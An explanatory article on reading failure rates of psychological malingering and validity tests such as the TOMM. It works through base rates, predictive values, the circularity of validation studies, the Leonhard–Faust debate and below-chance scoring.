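# How to Interpret Failure Rates on Malingering and Deception Tests Without Ground Truth

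## What a failed validity test shows and the numbers needed to read it

Psychologists use validity tests to check whether they can trust an examinee's other test scores and reported symptoms. A neuropsychologist infers the state of someone's memory, attention and reasoning from these, so the examinee has to try on the tests and describe symptoms truthfully. A performance validity test (PVT) is a test, usually easy even for impaired people, that shows whether someone's scores reflect their real ability. A symptom validity test (SVT) is a scale that detects exaggerated or false reports of symptoms. Older writing also uses "SVT" for PVTs.

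Clinicians long regarded validity tests as tools for court cases. According to *Validity Assessment in Clinical Settings* (Schroeder and Martin, 2022), they expected nearly all ordinary patients to produce valid data, since a patient who wants help has little reason to mislead. They expected invalid data mainly from people with money or a criminal verdict at stake. They saw invalid results as much the same thing as malingering, which is intentionally faking or exaggerating symptoms for an external gain such as compensation. Some psychologists called the tests "malingering tests". Later research found invalid results in ordinary clinics too.

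Much of that research reports a failure rate, the share of examinees who score on the failing side of a cutoff. This rate can differ from the share who are faking, because some honest examinees fail and some fakers pass. Outside the laboratory, there is usually no record of who was faking, so nobody can count these errors directly. Researchers who evaluate AI models face a similar problem when a classifier marks some percentage of a model's answers as deceptive.

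### What counts as failing

The psychologist Tom Tombaugh published the Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM) in 1996, and Schroeder and Martin describe it as the most commonly used PVT in North America. The examiner shows 50 drawings of common objects for three seconds each, then 50 pairs of drawings, each with one the examinee has just seen and one new one. The examinee picks the familiar drawing in each pair. The examiner then repeats the whole procedure (Trial 2). About fifteen minutes later, an optional Retention trial repeats the choices without showing the original drawings again first. Each right answer earns a point, so guessing yields about 25 out of 50 on each trial.

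*Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* defines failure as a score below 45 on Trial 2 or on Retention. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* defines it as 45 or less, so an examinee with exactly 45 right answers fails instead of passing. Anyone comparing failure rates between studies has to check which cutoff each one used. Both cutoffs are far above chance. The idea is that picture recognition is much easier than it looks, so a faker will overestimate how badly a person with real memory loss would do.

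MHS, which publishes the TOMM and has a financial interest in it, reports that people in the severely impaired range on ordinary memory tests still do extremely well on the TOMM. That claim has limits. Roor, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population*, excluded patients with dementia or intellectual disability from their review because performance validity tests produce too many false positives in those groups at the standard cutoffs.

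*Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering* reports an experiment in which twenty participants took the TOMM under instructions to fake and twenty under instructions not to. On Trial 2, the honest group averaged 49.95 out of 50, and nobody in it scored under 49. The fakers averaged about 33, with scores ranging from 6 to 50.

An SVT assesses the symptoms a person reports rather than their ability. The Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS) is a questionnaire of 75 true-or-false statements about psychiatric, cognitive and neurological complaints. Each answer that claims a symptom genuine patients seldom report raises the score, and a score above the manual's cutoff of 14 is a fail. When Richard Rogers, a psychologist who studies feigning, and his colleagues tried that cutoff on a sample of inpatients, 72% of the genuine responders went over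 it, so on some wards most honest patients would fail.

### Low score, invalid performance, intent and gain

A failed performance validity test (PVT) establishes that the score was low. People use it to support three stronger claims: that the performance was invalid, meaning that the results do not reflect the examinee's real ability; that the examinee performed this way on purpose; and that the examinee did so for external gain. Establishing malingering requires establishing all three.

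A low score is still valid if the examinee could not do better, as with some patients with dementia. But psychologists design PVTs to detect invalid performance, and for many purposes that is all they need to know. Schroeder and Martin cite research by Green and colleagues in which invalidity explained roughly half of the variance in cognitive test scores, compared with 11% for education and 4% for age. With an effect that large, a clinician who accepts that a performance was invalid should stop treating the examinee's other scores as accurate, whatever caused the invalidity.

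Intent is harder to establish. Roor and colleagues mention a lack of engagement with the task alongside malingering as a cause of invalid performance, and a bored or exhausted examinee may fail without trying to deceive anyone. Drob, Meehan and Waxman (2009), in *Clinical and Conceptual Problems in the Attribution of Malingering in Forensic Evaluations*, add Ganser syndrome, in which, according to them, a person unknowingly produces sham symptoms of dementia or psychosis. Mrs. X, a patient in *Towards Solving the Riddle of Forgetting in Functional Amnesia*, had functional amnesia, a memory loss without brain damage that would explain it. She got 26, 15 and 23 items right on the three parts of the TOMM, failing by a wide margin. Her 15 is worse than guessing would normally produce, which psychologists usually take as a sign that someone recognised the right drawings and avoided them. The 26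 and the 23 are close to what guessing would produce, and they fit faking, lack of effort or a real disturbance of memory about equally well.

Even when a person is clearly feigning on purpose, the motive may be unclear. Drob and colleagues define factitious disorder as producing symptoms on purpose but for a reason outside conscious awareness. They also describe a patient whose amnesia was so obviously feigned that clinicians labelled him an outright malingerer. Records from an earlier hospital stay then showed a history of paranoia. He had feigned amnesia to hide things from the doctors, whom he took for government spies, and not to support a compensation claim.

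Rogers and others have objected that factitious disorder lacks clear criteria, and have proposed speaking of "feigning" instead. Drob and colleagues reply that malingering has no agreed criteria either. They add that people with factitious disorder or Ganser syndrome often score higher on malingering scales than actual malingerers do, but they cite only their own clinical experience for this. Both sides accept a finding from Rogers's research that the SIMS and two comparable instruments do not separate factitious presentations from malingering. A failure rate on such an instrument therefore cannot be a rate of malingering, whichever side is right about the diagnosis. A PVT failure rate could at most measure invalid performance, which is the condition meant in all the arithmetic below.

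### A thousand examinees

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of people taking a PVT who actually perform invalidly. Sensitivity is the share of invalid performers whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of valid performers whom it passes, and one minus specificity is the false positive rate. Roor and colleagues, citing an earlier meta-analysis, give 0.69 and 0.90 as typical sensitivity and specificity for stand-alone PVTs. The 0.90 partly reflects a choice by test developers, who pick cutoffs that fail at most 10% of valid performers.

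With those two values fixed, everything else in the table follows from the base rate.

| Out of 1,000 examinees | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid performers | 100 | 300 |
| who fail (true positives) | 69 | 207 |
| who pass (misses) | 31 | 93 |
| Valid performers | 900 | 700 |
| who fail (false positives) | 90 | 70 |
| who pass | 810 | 630 |
| All failures | 159 | 277 |
| Failure rate | 15.9% | 27.7% |
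| Positive predictive value | 43% | 75% |

The positive predictive value is the share of failures that are truly invalid, which is what someone interpreting a single failed test wants to know. It rises from 43% (69 of 159) in one column to 75% (207 of 277) in the other, although the test is the same. At a base rate of 10%, there are so many valid performers that the 10% of them who fail (90 people) outnumber the invalid performers who fail (69). Both base rates are plausible. In a survey that Drob and colleagues cite, neuropsychologists suspected malingering in 8% of their medical cases and 30% of their disability cases.

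The 75% is only the probability of invalid performance. The probability of malingering is that figure multiplied by the share of those 207 people who acted intentionally, and then by the share of those acting intentionally who did so for gain. If these shares were 80% and 70%, the probability of malingering given a failure would be 42%. The 80% and 70% are invented, and validation studies of the test don't help estimate the real shares.

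The likelihood ratio measures how much a failure changes the odds that a performance is invalid, whatever the base rate. It is the failure rate among invalid performers divided by the failure rate among valid ones, here 0.69 ÷ 0.10 = 6.9. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a failure. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, which become 0.77 to 1 after a failure, a probability of 43%. A base rate of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, which become 2.96 to 1, or 75%.

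A more sensitive test helps less than expected. Drob and colleagues give an example with 1,000 defendants and a test that correctly classifies nine in ten malingerers and nine in ten genuinely ill defendants. At a base rate of 10%, it flags 90 malingerers and 90 genuinely ill defendants, so the positive predictive value is 50%. Raising sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.90 adds only seven percentage points because the test still produces 90 false positives.

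They then misstate the result of their own example. They write that such a test might lead to a guilty finding for "fully half the innocent defendants", but it would do so for 90 of the 900 innocent defendants, or 10%. Half is the share of flagged defendants who are innocent.

Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen's *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955) is the classic statement of the base-rate argument in psychological testing. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, the two psychologists had noticed colleagues treating a sign's sensitivity as if it were its predictive accuracy, which is like concluding that most people who fail a test are fakers because most fakers fail it. Meehl and Rosen considered a test efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would, a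 standard that would be hard for many tests to meet. They complained that nobody could check this for most published tests because base rates were "virtually never reported".

By the table's figures, at a base rate of 10%, a psychologist who ignores the test and calls everyone valid is right 900 times in 1,000, while one who follows the test is right 69 + 810 = 879 times. At 30%, following the test is right 837 times and ignoring it 700. The two approaches are equally accurate at a base rate of about 12.7%, which is also where the positive predictive value reaches 50%. Below that rate, a failure taken alone is more likely to be false than true. PVTs can still be useful there, because this count treats a missed case and a wrongly doubted patient as equally bad, and few clinicians would.

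Published predictive values need the same care because they depend on the base rate in the study. *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering* reports a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 100% for the TOMM, and therefore a positive predictive value of 100%. Half the participants were faking by design, and the specificity estimate comes from twenty honest people. If the true false positive rate were 10%, all twenty would pass about one time in eight. In a clinic with that false positive rate, the same 80% sensitivity and a base rate of 10%, the positive predictive value would be 47%.

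### One equation, three unknowns

The failures in each column of the table come from two sources, and adding them up gives an identity:

**failure rate = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)**

For the first column, the failure rate is 0.69 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.159. The failure rate is an average of the sensitivity and the false positive rate, weighted by the base rate.

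Without an all-knowing observer, we know only the left-hand side of the equation, the failure rate. The right-hand side has three unknowns (base rate, sensitivity and specificity), and one equation cannot determine them. A failure rate of 15.9% fits the first column, where 43% of failures are true, but it fits other cases equally well. If nobody at the clinic performed invalidly and the test has a specificity of 0.841, every failure is false. If the test is perfect and the base rate is 15.9%, every failure is true. A cautious test with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.98 gives the same failure rate at a base rate of 29%, and then about nine failures in ten are true. Testing a million people would measure the failure rate more precisely, but all four explanations would still fit.

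The term "base rate" can hide the difference between failing a validity test and performing invalidly. Roor and colleagues pool 47 studies with 6,484 patients to estimate the "base rate of PVT failure", which is a failure rate, the left-hand side of the equation. Anyone who put it into Bayes' rule as the base rate of invalid performance would be counting false positives as cases. At a specificity of 0.90, a clinic where every patient performed validly would still report 10% failures.

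Going further requires more information. If earlier studies supply the sensitivity and specificity, and these hold for the people being tested, the base rate can be calculated from the failure rate. If an investigator instead knows the base rates of two groups, and they differ, the two failure rates can be used to calculate sensitivity and specificity, provided the test is equally accurate in both groups. The University of Minnesota's *All Publications of Paul E. Meehl* lists a 1966 article by Robyn Dawes and Meehl on this approach, called mixed group validation. Giving the same people three tests yields seven independent frequencies of pass-and-fail patterns for seven unknowns (one base rate, three sensitivities and three specificities). This method assumes conditional independence, meaning that among people of the same true status, failing one test does not change the chance of failing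 another. Adding groups with unknown base rates does not help with a single test, because each group adds one equation and one unknown. But two tests in two groups with different base rates give six independent frequencies for six unknowns, if conditional independence holds and each test is as accurate in one group as in the other.

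## Where the published accuracy figures come from

To measure a test's sensitivity, a researcher needs a group of people who are certainly performing invalidly, and to measure its specificity, a group who certainly are not. In much of medicine, an independent standard, called the criterion, determines who belongs in which group. A biopsy, for instance, can show whether a scan was right about a tumour. Malingering has no such standard because nobody else can observe an examinee's intention or motive, and a person with a settlement or a sentence at stake has good reason not to disclose them. Confessions are rare. Video of a claimant lifting furniture with an arm they said they couldn't use is also too rare to fill a validation study, and people caught this way are probably not the most careful fakers.

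Even a full confession might not give a yes-or-no answer about malingering. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) repeats a distinction by Resnick and colleagues between pure malingering (inventing symptoms), partial malingering (exaggerating real ones) and false imputation (blaming real symptoms on the wrong cause). Someone who blames an old memory problem on last year's car accident can try his hardest on every test, so he would pass a PVT while making a false claim. In *Invited Commentary* (2023), Faust, who has worked for decades as an expert for both plaintiffs and defendants, describes asking about twenty lawyers which presentation was most common in head injury cases. Almost all chose "injured and embellishing/exaggerating", which matches partial malingering. Twenty lawyers are too few to establish a prevalence figure, but if they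 are even roughly right, studies that divide people into malingerers and honest patients have no proper category for the most common kind of head injury litigant.

Invalid performance is slightly easier to identify because it doesn't depend on motive. But doing so still requires knowing what an examinee would have scored with full effort, which is also unknown. As a substitute, researchers either tell volunteers to fake or sort real examinees by a set of rules.

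### Volunteers told to fake

In a simulation study, the researcher instructs some participants to feign impairment and others to do their best. The label comes from the instruction, which has the advantage of not depending on any validity test. Simulation studies also tend to produce excellent results. *Malingering Detection of Cognitive Impairment With the b Test* describes the sensitivity and specificity of one widely used memory test, the Medical Symptom Validity Test, as "impressively high" in experiments that compared controls with people instructed to feign. But neither group necessarily resembles the people who later take the test in a clinic or a lawyer's office.

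Volunteers have little to lose if they fake badly. Some will overdo it, which makes the test look more sensitive than it would be against a careful litigant. Others will hardly try and will be counted as misses, which makes the test look less sensitive. In the TOMM experiment with twenty instructed fakers, the highest score among them was a perfect 50. Whoever got it may have ignored the instructions, or may have recognised the test and decided to fake elsewhere. That person is labelled a faker in either case, although only in the second did they beat the test.

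Coaching can only lower a test's sensitivity, so the published figure will be too high for a litigant who has looked up how PVTs work if the simulators in the study could not. Faust describes a 2017 master's thesis by Kovach, who gave volunteers a short explanation of the TOMM and showed them how to recognise it from pictures that anyone could find online within seconds. She then asked them to feign as convincingly as possible. A considerable share produced abnormal scores on genuine memory tests, and all of them passed the TOMM. The thesis is unpublished, and the 100% miss rate applies only to the volunteers who looked impaired on the other tests. Still, those are the fakers who matter most, because they would leave the clinic with a convincing record of memory loss. It is hard to find out how many litigants know this much, because a well-prepared one looks like an honest patient.

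Studies that use healthy volunteers as the honest group overstate specificity for patients with real impairments, because healthy people find a PVT trivial and produce very few false positives. Faust gives an example with Digit Span, an ordinary test of repeating strings of numbers that psychologists also use as a validity check. The average score is 10, with a standard deviation of 3, and he takes 5 or lower as the failing range. A 5 is one and two-thirds standard deviations below the expected score for a person with an IQ of 100. The expected score for a person with an IQ of 80 is about 6, so a 5 is only a third of a standard deviation below it, well within the normal scatter between subtests. The cutoff is therefore much more likely to misclassify an honest person with an IQ of 80 than one with an IQ of 100.

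Using patients as controls helps if they are as ill as the people who will take the test. Faust notes that most PVT research concerns head injury, mainly mild head injury and concussion. Severe carbon monoxide poisoning, by contrast, can damage memory so badly that a patient might fail several memory-based PVTs without faking. Leonhard (2023), in *Quo Vadis Forensic Neuropsychological Malingering Determinations?*, also cites a study in which 45 to 75% of patients with various brain injuries failed PVTs when distracted, so a specificity of 0.90 cannot apply to those patients under those conditions.

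### Litigants sorted by rule

In a known-groups study, the researcher takes real examinees, usually people with a claim or a criminal case, and applies a set of rules to decide who was malingering. These examinees have the same kinds of motives, illnesses and access to coaching as the people who take the test in practice. But the researcher doesn't know in advance who is malingering, so the group labels are only as accurate as the rules.

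Daniel Slick, Elisabeth Sherman and Grant Iverson published the most influential rules in 1999, for "malingered neurocognitive dysfunction". Examiners looked for an external incentive (criterion A), evidence from neuropsychological testing (B) and evidence from what the examinee reported (C), and checked that no psychiatric, neurological or developmental condition fully explained the behaviour (D). The combination determined which of three verdicts they reached. "Definite" malingering required a score significantly below chance on a forced-choice test. "Probable" required strongly suggestive evidence. "Possible" covered weaker evidence, and also people who would have met a higher category if the examiner could have ruled out another cause.

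The same three authors revised the rules two decades later. Sherman, Slick and Iverson (2020), in *Multidimensional Malingering Criteria for Neuropsychological Assessment*, replaced the three verdicts with a single yes or no, which now requires all of the following:

- **A. Incentive.** The examinee has a clear and substantial external reason to feign, such as a settlement, a prescription or an escape from prosecution.
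- **B. Invalid presentation.** The examiner observes a compelling inconsistency, or validity tests supply the evidence. For PVTs this means invalid scores on at least two, with a low false positive rate (they give 0.10), or one score significantly below chance. SVTs can also meet the criterion.
- **C. Marked discrepancy.** The test results or reported symptoms clash with the known course of the illness, with records, or with the account of a reliable informant who has little stake in the outcome.
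- **D. No other full explanation.** Conditions such as moderate to severe dementia or an IQ below 60 can rule the diagnosis out.

Two of the changes matter for accuracy figures. A single ordinary failure no longer suffices when an examinee takes several PVTs, because valid performers fairly often do poorly on one of them. The revised criteria also drop the category of "definite" malingering. Sherman and colleagues had expected a good share of malingerers to score below chance, but later research suggested that most do not. They add that deliberate deception also defines factitious disorder, so even a score below chance cannot establish the motive.

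Under criterion D, the examiner assumes that the invalid presentation was an "informed, rational, and volitional attempt" to obtain the incentive unless some serious condition accounts for it. The examiner therefore presumes intent and gain by default, although a failed PVT establishes neither. Criterion C should provide some protection because it requires evidence from outside the tests, but Faust doubts that it provides much. Neuropsychological scores predict everyday functioning only modestly well, so an expert who searches thoroughly for discrepancies will almost always find some.

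Sherman and colleagues write that researchers calibrated the cutoffs for almost all of the most common PVTs, and many common SVTs, against groups defined by the 1999 criteria. They list six such studies for the TOMM alone. They also describe the people in this research as "verified malingerers", although the verification consisted of meeting those criteria.

The sensitivity of 0.69 and specificity of 0.90 in the arithmetic for a thousand examinees come from Sollman and Berry's 2011 meta-analysis. They averaged results for five stand-alone PVTs, including the TOMM, across studies of both designs. Some of the "malingerers" behind the 0.69 were therefore volunteers following instructions, and others were litigants who met a set of criteria. Averaging reduces random error, but it doesn't remove an error that most of the studies share.

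### Tests that validate other tests

The 2020 rules accept two failed performance validity tests (PVTs) as evidence under criterion B, and the 1999 rules also used test results. When researchers sort people into groups by these rules and use the groups to validate another PVT, they are partly measuring how well that PVT agrees with other PVTs.

Some versions of the rules include specific tests. In 2005, Bianchini and colleagues adapted the Slick criteria to pain-related disability. According to *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees*, a person could meet the adapted criteria by having an external incentive, failing any one of three named PVTs (including the TOMM) and scoring in the failing range on one of two symptom scales. Sherman and colleagues report that researchers later used these criteria to calibrate several PVT and SVT cutoffs.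 Validating the TOMM against these criteria would partly mean checking it against itself. Leaving the TOMM out of the criteria for that study would remove this direct overlap, but the remaining tests might still misclassify the same people.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Malingering assessment after severe traumatic brain injury in forensic psychology*, used a simpler criterion. They sorted 420 people with severe brain injuries into malingering, partly cooperative and fully cooperative groups by their results on one forced-choice digit memory test. They then examined whether a symptom questionnaire could serve as a new validity indicator. This design can show that the questionnaire agrees with the digit test, but not whether either one correctly identifies malingering.

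Circularity usually makes a new test look more accurate than it is, but it can also make one look less accurate. Suppose researchers use the PVT as their criterion for the thousand examinees in the column with a base rate of 30%. It labels 277 people invalid, 207 of them correctly, and 723 people valid, 630 of them correctly. The researchers then validate a perfect test, one that flags all 300 invalid performers and nobody else. It agrees with the criterion on 207 of the 277 people labelled invalid and 630 of the 723 labelled valid, so they would report a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 87%. A copy of the old PVT, with the same items in a new booklet, would score 100% on both despite adding no information.

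The direction of the bias depends on whether the new test shares the criterion's errors. The published accuracy is too high if the same honest patients with poor memories fail both tests and the same well-coached fakers pass both, but too low if the tests' errors are unrelated. PVTs have a lot in common, since most test memory and most rely on looking harder than they are. Faust expects inflated accuracy to be the usual outcome, and points out that a better test may look flawed because researchers will read its disagreements with the old ones as errors.

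### The cases left out

Rules like these leave some people in neither group. A study might classify examinees as invalid if they fail two or more PVTs and valid if they fail none, which leaves out those who fail exactly one. Most studies that used the 1999 criteria combined "definite" and "probable" cases into the malingering group and dropped the "possible" cases. According to Faust, studies exclude up to half of their cases as too close to call, and some exclude more.

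Dropping the indeterminate cases makes the groups cleaner, but it also raises both sensitivity and specificity if the test does worse on those cases than on the clear ones. Suppose 400 people take a PVT, 200 of them truly invalid and 200 truly valid. The researchers classify half of each group correctly and leave the other half indeterminate. Among the clear cases, 69 of the 100 invalid performers fail the PVT, and so do 10 of the 100 valid ones. The researchers report a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.90.

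Suppose that 40 of the 100 invalid performers among the indeterminate cases fail the test, as do 20 of the 100 valid performers. These rates are invented, but a test that relies on crude underperformance would probably do worse on people whose underperformance is hard to see. Across all cases, 109 of 200 invalid performers fail, a sensitivity of 0.545, and 30 of 200 valid performers fail, a specificity of 0.85. The table compares these figures with those from two other assumptions about the excluded cases.

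| Treatment of the 200 indeterminate cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.69 | 0.90 | 6.9 |
| Include them; 40% of the invalid and 20% of the valid fail | 0.545 | 0.85 | 3.6 |
| Include them; the test does no better than a coin toss | 0.595 | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| Count every one as an error | 0.345 | 0.45 | 0.6 |

A failure in the second row is roughly half as strong as evidence as a failure in the first. The positive predictive value falls from 43% to 29% at a base rate of 10%, and from 75% to 61% at a base rate of 30%. A clinician who relies on the published figures of 0.69 and 0.90 would not know this, because those figures don't show how many people the researchers excluded.

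Faust also argues that a test looks more accurate when a study drops more of the hard cases, and that studies of different tests drop different shares. A ranking of PVTs by published accuracy may therefore partly reflect how many cases the researchers excluded, and a psychologist who picks the top-ranked test may be picking a worse one. He also thinks the exclusions are holding the field back, because psychologists don't learn much about the people they can't yet classify by studying those they can, and the people they can't classify are the ones who most need a good test.

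### Leonhard's critique and the replies

Christoph Leonhard, a psychologist at The Chicago School, set out these problems in a two-part review in 2023. The first part covered statistics, chiefly whether psychologists may combine tests that correlate with one another, and Paul Jewsbury wrote a largely statistical reply to it. In the second part, on methods, Leonhard argued that researchers routinely treat simulation studies as if they had tested real litigants. He also argued that they exclude close cases, and when he accounted for these, accuracy fell well below the levels claimed. He objected that they present construct validation (showing that a test correlates with other tests of the same thing) as if it were criterion validation (showing that it matches an independent standard), although only criterion validation can yield a true sensitivity. Finally, he used QUADAS-2, a standard checklist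 for bias in studies of diagnostic tests, to rate the TOMM validation studies from roughly the test's first twenty years, and found all of them at high risk of bias.

That last result sounds worse than it is. One QUADAS-2 criterion is whether the reference standard is likely to classify people correctly, and no malingering researcher can judge that with much confidence. A rating of high risk of bias also doesn't measure the size of the bias, so a study with that rating might still be close to the truth. The criticism about excluded cases is more damaging because researchers could have avoided it. They could at least have reported how the people they excluded scored.

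Faust agrees with most of this. He accepts that common research practices inflate accuracy figures, perhaps substantially, and that the causes include excluding hard cases and using correlated tests as criteria. According to Leonhard, Shane Bush focused more on the consequences than the methods. He asked whether testimony about malingering still meets the Daubert standard, which American judges use to decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough to admit.

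Faust objects that Leonhard treated all the excluded cases as misclassified. This can't be right, because in the last row of the table it gives a failure a likelihood ratio below 1, which would make failing the PVT evidence of valid performance. A test could get every unclear case wrong only if it separated valid from invalid performance perfectly and its results were then reversed. Faust suggests chance as a comparison, which is a more sensible floor. Even at chance, the likelihood ratio in the example drops from 6.9 to 2.0, so the correction weakens Leonhard's numbers but his point still holds.

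Leonhard and Faust also disagree about whether progress requires a gold standard. Leonhard wants validation studies to follow the guidelines for medical diagnostics, and suggests that their design may depend on an incontrovertible standard for who is malingering. Faust replies that sciences often start with a poor criterion and improve on it, as when people who could only judge temperature by touch developed the thermometer. The comparison holds only partly, because a thermometer doesn't make the same mistakes as a hand, while PVTs validated against similar PVTs may well repeat each other's mistakes. In that case, the process Faust describes would favour a copy of an existing test over a perfect test. His argument works best for criteria other than memory-based PVTs, such as records and observed behaviour.

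Faust's strongest objection is that Leonhard reduces construct validity to a study of correlations. Faust follows Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in treating it as a broad programme of deriving predictions from a theory and testing them, including by experiment. Leonhard answers that he was using the term in its narrower sense from measurement theory, so the dispute is partly about definitions. Psychologists could have good reason from such a programme to believe that PVTs measure something real and still not know whether the sensitivity is 0.69 or 0.50.

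In his rejoinder, Leonhard asks readers not to put much weight on any particular number in his reviews, since he derived them from studies he considers flawed. He writes that the true base rate of malingering and the true validity of any method for detecting it are unknown. He does not defend counting every excluded case as an error. He adds that when the American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology updated its consensus statement on validity testing in 2021, it raised only one of the problems on his list, that of close cases, and concluded that more research was needed. Reviewers of the whole exchange also called for more research in 2024.

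By then the argument had moved to the courts. Leonhard and Leonhard (2024), in *Neuropsychological Malingering Determination*, called the practice an "illusion of scientific lie detection", and in a second article, *Through Smoke and Mirrors* (2024), they argued that judges can and should exclude such testimony under Daubert. *The (Small) World of Validity Test Research According to Leonhard and Leonhard* (2024) rejects the first article as unconvincing, objecting to its narrow literature review and naive reliance on medical standards. It also warns that such attacks could reduce research funding, but that has no bearing on whether the attacks are correct. Its better argument is that the label "malingering tests" is a straw man, because psychologists design PVTs and SVTs to detect underperformance and overreporting, whatever the cause.

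The two sides disagree less about the purpose of the tests than they seem to. Leonhard himself compares PVTs to the control line on a Covid test. If the line doesn't appear, the result is unusable, but the reason is still unknown. In practice, however, 47.8% of forensic neuropsychologists in a survey he cites relied exclusively on PVT and SVT scores to determine malingering.

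## Scores below chance as evidence that needs no outside label

A psychologist can interpret a score far below chance without comparing it with the scores of known malingerers. A forced-choice test requires an answer to every item, so an examinee who remembers nothing has to guess, and will get about half the items right if each has two choices. An examinee who scores much lower than that must have some knowledge of which answers are right and be picking the wrong ones.

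If a tone sounds in one of two intervals, a person who hears nothing can only guess which one, so far more wrong answers than guessing would produce suggest that the person heard it. *A Bayesian Latent Group Analysis for Detecting Poor Effort* (Ortega, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2012) traces the clinical use of this idea to 1975, when Pankratz, Fausti and Peed tested a young patient who had repeatedly sought compensation, to find out whether he was malingering or had a real or hysterical loss of hearing.

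The TOMM's usual cutoff of about 45 comes from studies of labelled groups, so any doubts about the labels also apply to the cutoff. By contrast, the chance level depends only on the number of choices.

### The arithmetic for fifty items

Suppose an examinee guesses on all 50 items of a two-choice test. The probability of getting k or fewer right is

**P(k or fewer right) = [C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,k)] ÷ 2⁵⁰**

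where C(50,i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 50 answers are right. The average is 25 and the standard deviation is about 3.5.

| Score or lower | Probability for a pure guesser | Guessers caught out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 16.1% | 1,611 |
| 19 | 5.9% | 595 |
| 18 | 3.2% | 325 |
| 16 | 0.77% | 77 |
| 15 | 0.33% | 33 |
| 12 | 0.015% | 1 or 2 |

The one-sided probability of scoring at or below a given number by chance drops under 5% at 18 and under 1% at 16. *Towards Solving the Riddle of Forgetting in Functional Amnesia* requires a score below 18 because it uses a 95% interval, with 2.5% in each tail.

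If 10,000 people with no memory of the drawings took the test honestly, a psychologist using the cutoff of 18 would wrongly conclude that about 325 of them had avoided the right answers. But very few honest examinees guess on every item. Someone who recognises just ten drawings and guesses on the other forty would score 18 or lower only about once in 11,000 attempts. If 100 of 10,000 honest examinees remembered nothing and the rest recognised only ten drawings, the psychologist would misjudge about four of them. The false positive rate is therefore at most 3.2%, and probably far lower.

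That ceiling applies to a single score. Someone who guesses on all three parts of the TOMM has a 9.4% chance of scoring 18 or lower on at least one. Mrs. X, the patient with functional amnesia, scored 26, 15 and 23. A guesser would score 15 or lower on a given part only 0.33% of the time, but would do so on at least one of the three parts about 1% of the time. Her total of 64 out of 150 is even less unusual, since a guesser would score that low about 4% of the time. Her scores are still evidence of avoidance, but weaker than the 15 alone suggests.

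*Determination of the smoking gun of intent* (Binder and Chafetz, 2017) proposes a significance level of 0.20 instead of 0.05. On a 50-item test, that would raise the cutoff to 21, and five times as many pure guessers would score at or below it. The change could still be reasonable for claimants with mild injuries, since hardly any of them would genuinely need to guess on every item, but it would be a bad choice on a ward for patients with severe amnesia.

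### Most suspected malingerers score above chance

*Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) compared three tests in 1,032 people examined in a forensic private practice, who reported head injuries, toxic exposure or chronic pain. Below-chance scores were about equally common on the Portland Digit Recognition Test and the Word Memory Test, and less common on the TOMM. On the first two tests, the sections that seem harder produced more below-chance scores, perhaps because fakers feel safer giving many wrong answers when the task looks difficult. People who took several tests were more likely to score below chance on at least one.

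The share of suspected malingerers who score this low depends on the setting. *Negative Response Bias and Malingering during Neuropsychological Assessment in Criminal Forensic Settings* (Denney, 2008) describes 105 American criminal defendants whom Denney and his colleagues classified by the 1999 Slick criteria. They judged 32% to be probable malingerers and another 22% to be definite ones, the category that requires a below-chance score. So about 41% of those classified as malingering had scored below chance, even though the defendants took several validity measures and faced prison.

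Young similarly breaks down a sample of 161 disability claimants. Of these, 38.5% were probable or definite malingerers, but only 24 people (15%) were definite. If "definite" has its usual meaning, about 39% of the suspected malingerers scored below chance.

These percentages are not true sensitivities, because nobody knows how many malingerers the criteria missed or how many of the "probable" cases were honest. But they suggest that a below-chance rule misses most malingerers, even in groups with a lot at stake. Experimental results are similar. The twenty volunteers told to fake the TOMM averaged about 33, well above chance. Ortega and colleagues also found that the below-chance rule had low sensitivity in two experiments with instructed fakers, one of which compared coached fakers with stroke patients.

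A score above chance is weak evidence of honesty. If the below-chance rule detected 40% of malingerers and had almost no false positives, a score that wasn't below chance would lower the probability of malingering from 30% to only about 20%. According to Ortega and colleagues, test developers introduced cutoffs such as the TOMM's because the below-chance rule missed so many malingerers.

The ceiling on false positives also sets a minimum for how many people in a group avoided right answers. Denney reports an estimate that 25% of criminal defendants who claimed amnesia scored below chance on forced-choice tests. Suppose each took one test at the 5% level. Even if all the others were guessing, only 5% of them would have scored that low, so at least (25% − 5%) / 95%, or 21%, of the defendants must have been avoiding right answers. Apart from sampling error, this lower bound needs no estimate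 of the test's sensitivity. An ordinary failure rate gives no such bound, because nobody can calculate from first principles how often honest patients score under 45.

### Avoidance without a motive

A score far below chance is strong evidence that the examinee had information about the right answers and that this information led them to choose the wrong ones. Someone who misunderstood the instructions and pointed at the new drawing each time would also score close to zero, without intending to deceive. The TOMM makes this unlikely because the examiner tells the examinee after each choice whether it was correct, as *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes.

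Psychologists often infer intent from the avoidance of right answers. In a review of 374 patients' scores on the Victoria Symptom Validity Test, Loring, Larrabee and colleagues defined "intentional response distortion" as a score statistically below chance on the hard items. This definition is reasonable for most patients, but the score can't show that a patient was aware of avoiding right answers. If Drob and colleagues are right about Ganser syndrome, a person with the syndrome might do so unknowingly.

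*A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* calls below-chance scores the best determinant of malingering. They may be the best evidence PVTs can offer, but the patient who believed his doctors were government spies could have scored 5 out of 50 without wanting compensation.

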